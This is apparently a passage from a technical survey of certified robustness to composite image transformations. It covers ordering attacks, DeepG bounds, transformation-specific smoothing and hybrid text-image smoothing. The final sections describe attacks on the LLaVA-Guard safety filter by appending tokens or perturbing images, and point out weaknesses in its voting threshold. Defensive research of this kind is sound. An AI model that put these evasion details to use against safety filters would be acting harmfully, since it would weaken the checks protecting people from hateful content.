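To choose the order without trying all 720, the attack keeps a table of weights with one row per step and one column per change. At each step, it blends the results of all the changes according to their weights, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the table. It raises the weights that increase the loss, then uses the Sinkhorn iteration to rescale the table so that each row and column still adds up to 1. At the end, it uses the table to pick one change for each step.

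The table shows the percent accuracy under attack of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The last two rows show ℓ∞-trained networks that Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned on their own attack.

| Training | Clean | Five changes, no noise, chosen order | All six, random order | All six, chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 87.0 | 21.3 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Perceptual, self-measured | 82.4 | 17.5 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
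| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| Composite, random order | 82.3 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 18.8 |
| Composite, chosen order | 82.1 | 66.6 | 32.3 | 21.8 |

The perceptually trained networks have only 2.5% accuracy when all six changes are applied in sequence. Ordinary training does better than ℓ∞ or perceptual training against the five changes other than noise.

On ImageNet, the fine-tuned network's clean accuracy was 60.0%. Its accuracy fell to 51.0% under hue changes alone, 38.9% under five changes, and 11.8% once noise was included.

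Hsiung and colleagues also found that the ten best ℓ∞ defences on RobustBench ranked differently under their attack, with a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.38. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the random-order and chosen-order versions of their attack agreed even less with each other (0.16). The rankings of these ten networks may be mostly noise.

### Linear bounds over a range of angles

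Mislav Balunović and colleagues introduced DeepG, a deterministic certificate for geometric changes, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that a bound-propagation verifier needs linear constraints on the pixels, which rotations do not provide. DeepG computes such constraints, which contain every rotated image, and passes them to the bound-propagation verifier DeepPoly.

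For each pixel, DeepG looks for two linear functions of the angle, one that is never above the pixel's value and one that is never below it. Suppose an image rotates from 0° to 10°, and a pixel at the edge of a stroke brightens as t², where t goes from 0 to 1. DeepG finds the lower line as follows:

1. Sample some angles. At t = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, the pixel's values are 0, 0.0625, 0.5625 and 1.
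2. Solve a linear program for the highest line that stays at or below these samples. The solution is t − 0.1875.
3. Check the angles between the samples. At t = 0.5 the line is at 0.3125 but the pixel is only at 0.25, so the line is not yet a valid bound. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the pixel can change between checked angles, which gives a bound on the largest violation, here 0.0625.
4. Lower the line by that amount, to t − 0.25.

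The same steps give the upper line, t. The two lines are 0.25 apart at any given angle, whereas an interval would allow any value from 0 to 1. The bounds for all pixels also depend on the same t, so the verifier can account for one pixel brightening as another darkens.

Splitting the range tightens the bounds further. In the example, using ten 1° pieces reduces the gap from 0.25 to 0.0025, but each piece needs its own bounds and verifier run.

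A sequence of changes is a single function of several parameters, so DeepG can bound it in the same way, with planes instead of lines. However, the numbers of pieces for each parameter multiply, so sixty pieces for the angle and sixty for the scale make 3,600 combinations. The function also fixes the order of the changes, so a different order requires a separate proof.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, report that DeepG's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 62.5% for rotations up to 10° and 10.6% for rotations up to 30°, compared with 20.2% and 0.0% for plain intervals. Neither method certified anything for scaling by up to 30%. They gave both earlier methods up to 1,000 seconds per image.

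Later verifiers are faster or give tighter bounds. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, report a verifier for graphics cards that is 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones. It is fast enough to use during training, and they also verified a network for autonomous driving. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each bounding line with several. In the example, two lines below the curve would reduce the largest gap there from 0.25 to 0.0625. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, improve both the linear bounds and the Lipschitz step, and report that their tool, Super-DeepG, is more precise and faster than earlier ones.

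### Changes whose parameters combine

Transformation-Specific Smoothing (TSS) takes a vote over randomly changed copies of the received image, so two changes in a row must be equivalent to a single change. This is the resolvability condition from GSmooth. For Gaussian blur the squared radii add, so blurring with squared radius 4 and then 9 is the same as blurring once with squared radius 13.

An adversary can only add blur, so Li and colleagues draw the random blur from an exponential distribution, which has only positive values. If its mean is m and the winning class has probability p, the certified squared radius is m·ln(1/(2(1 − p))). For m = 10 and p = 0.99 this is 39, compared with 23 for Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation.

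One certificate covers two changes when their parameters add up and their order does not matter. Suppose an adversary shifts an image sideways by t pixels and brightens it by b. Pixels that leave on one side return on the other, and brightness values are not clipped, so both parameters are exactly additive. The classifier votes over random shifts with σ = 5 pixels and independent random brightness changes with σ = 0.1, and the winning class has p = 0.99.

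Dividing each parameter by its σ turns the noise into a standard normal distribution in two dimensions. The ordinary smoothing theorem then certifies all pairs with

√((t/5)² + (b/0.1)²) < Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

| Shift | Largest certified brightness change |
|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.23 |
| 5 pixels | 0.21 |
| 10 pixels | 0.12 |
| 11.6 pixels | 0 |

The certificate allows a shift of 11.6 pixels or a brightness change of 0.23, but not both at once, because all parameters share one certified radius. At p = 0.99 that radius is 2.33σ, so five parameters can each change by one σ (√5 = 2.24) but six cannot (√6 = 2.45). Adding noise for each extra parameter also lowers p.

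Contrast complicates this because it changes the effective scale of any brightness noise added later. If the adversary has halved the contrast, brightness noise added to the received image has the same effect as noise twice as large added to the original. Li and colleagues first bound how much this wider noise can lower the vote, then apply a similar rule.

In two cases, the certified set differs from the set of images an attacker can submit. Li and colleagues certify brightness and contrast changes without clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1. Overexposed photographs lose detail through clipping, so they can lie outside the certified set. For shifts, Li and colleagues fill the empty edge with a reflection of the image and treat two successive shifts as one shift by their sum, which isn't exactly right. Shifting a row of pixels (a, b, c, d) right by one gives (b, a, b, c), and shifting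 it back gives (a, b, c, b), so d is lost.

### Rotation and scaling

Interpolation keeps rotation from being resolvable, so Li and colleagues do not vote over random rotations. They use ordinary Gaussian pixel noise and check a finite set of angles:

1. Rotate the original image by N evenly spaced angles.
2. Compute the smoothed classifier's ℓ2 radius at each of these images, and let R be the smallest one.
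3. Bound M, the largest ℓ2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of the N images.
4. If all N images receive the right class and M is less than R, every angle in the range is safe.

The defender adds noise to the received image, and the proof shows that this image is within distance R of a certified image. The proof therefore does not rely on two successive rotations being equal to one rotation by the sum of their angles.

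Bounding M requires a second, finer set of angles between the first ones and a Lipschitz constant for the distance. The finer angles need only distance calculations, not votes. With 556 angles and 200 finer ones in each gap, Li and colleagues bound M in under two seconds on average for a CIFAR-10 image. Voting at every finer angle would take about 110,000 votes of up to 10,000 noisy copies each. To save time, the procedure also stops sampling at an angle as soon as the radius there is provably larger than M, and stops entirely if any angle fails.

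To add a brightness change of up to b₀ and further pixel changes of ℓ2 size r, the classifier also votes over random brightness with standard deviation σ_b. The condition becomes

R > √((M + r)² + (σ·b₀/σ_b)²).

For example, with σ = 0.5 and M = 0.3, rotation alone requires p to be above 72.6%. Adding a brightness change of one σ_b raises this threshold to 87.8%, and also adding pixel changes of size 0.05 raises it to 88.9%.

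Certifying rotation combined with scaling takes much more computation, because neither is resolvable and both need a grid. With 556 values for each, the classifier's vote would have to be computed for about 309,000 images. Li and colleagues also warn that sequences of more than two changes tend to produce images that even people find hard to recognise. This could also apply to the six-step attack of Hsiung and colleagues, so some of its successes may be images whose true label has changed.

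### What TSS certified on ImageNet

The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 test images. The attacks adapt to the classifier. The undefended network has a clean accuracy of 74.4%.

| Change | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
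| Contrast and brightness ±40% | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur up to 10, shift up to 10 pixels, contrast and brightness ±20% | 32.8 | 47.4 | 4.0 |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 26.8 | 36.8 | 21.2 |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, ℓ2 0.05 | 26.6 | 36.4 | 14.0 |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30%, ℓ2 0.05 | 22.6 | 35.6 | 4.8 |

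For rotation alone, the smoothed classifier is no more accurate under attack than the undefended one, and for scaling it is 13 points worse. The pixel noise reduces accuracy more than rotation or scaling alone does. At σ = 0.5, the rotation classifier's clean accuracy is 46.2%. Smoothing clearly improves accuracy under attack when brightness also changes.

Adding brightness to rotation lowers certified accuracy by only 3.6 points, and adding ℓ2 changes lowers it by another 0.2. But an ℓ2 change of 0.05, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, shifts each value by about a thirtieth of a step on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ∞ noise in Hsiung and colleagues' attack did far more damage, and these certificates do not cover ℓ∞ noise at the usual sizes.

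The noise level also limits the certified radius. With random shifts of σ = 20 pixels, TSS certified no image at a radius of 100 pixels, because sampling 100,000 shifted copies of an image caps the radius at about 3.8σ, or 76 pixels. With σ = 40, it certified 55.4% of images at 100 pixels.

On CIFAR-10, TSS certified 70.6% for rotations up to 10° and 63.6% for rotations up to 30°, well above DeepG at the larger angle. However, DeepG's certificates are deterministic, while those of TSS hold with 99.9% confidence. TSS took 200 to 2,000 seconds to certify one ImageNet image.

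### Text and images altered together

Some inputs have both a discrete part, such as text, and a continuous part, such as an image. Changes to the two parts can come in any order, but separate certificates for them do not combine, because each assumes that the other part stays fixed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies both parts at once. Its classifier votes over copies of the input with random changes to the text and Gaussian noise on the image.

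The simplest text noise hides each token (a word or word fragment) with probability β. Suppose β = 0.8, the image noise has σ = 0.5, and the right answer gets 99% of the votes. The adversary changes one token. In the 20% of copies where that token is visible, the altered text may change every answer. In the worst case, all these votes are lost and 79% remain. Changing the image then reduces the remaining votes further. The right answer keeps its majority up to the following ℓ2 radii:

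| Changed tokens | Certified image radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.04 |

A text-only certificate would allow three changed tokens, and an image-only certificate would allow a radius of 1.16, but an adversary who combined both perturbations could change the outcome of the vote.

The general theorem gives the worst classifier consistent with the measured vote. To construct it, noisy copies are ranked by the ratio of their likelihood under the attacked input to their likelihood under the original. The classifier is right on the copies with the lowest ratios, up to a total probability of p under the original input. With text alone, many copies share the same ratio, so the cut-off can fall within a group of them. Gaussian noise on the image makes the ratios vary continuously, so there is exactly one cut-off, which can be found by bisection.

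Delattre and colleagues first tested the method on census records that mix numbers and categories, using a linear classifier. It certified over 30% of records at an ℓ2 radius of 1.9 when no categories were changed, but none beyond 0.75 when two were changed.

Their main test does concern a filter for text and images together, LLaVA-Guard, which labels a prompt with an image as safe or unsafe. Delattre and colleagues built 400 examples from a collection of hateful memes, keeping only those whose text and image are safe separately but unsafe together. The adversary appends tokens to the text and changes the image within an ℓ2 ball. For this test, the text noise replaces tokens with random ones, because hiding them gives weak certificates against appended text.

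| Method | Average image radius | Average appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76, with one token appended | 3.07 |

These averages cover only the 100 examples for which at least one method certified something. At an image radius of 0.5 with three appended tokens, certified accuracy was 38%, and with five or more tokens it was close to zero. When the adversary could replace any token in the prompt, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. Changing "love" to "hate" in one meme flipped the filter's answer.

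These numbers depend on an unusual voting rule. The smoothed filter calls an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are classified as unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. Delattre and colleagues call this conservative, because an attacker has to make almost every copy look safe. But when the share of unsafe votes is right at that threshold, a sample of 10,000 copies contains none about 63% of the time, so a deployed filter could easily miss an attack that the certificate covers. Rare mistakes on noisy copies could also make the filter flag harmless inputs, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

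The reported "safe" figure reached 74% under the paper's own attack at the certified budget. The paper defines this figure inconsistently, but if it is the share of copies labelled safe, the attack would already have succeeded against a majority vote.

Computing the full trade-off between text and image changes took about 500 seconds per input on one H100 graphics card, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone. Almost all of that time went into running LLaVA-Guard on the noisy copies.
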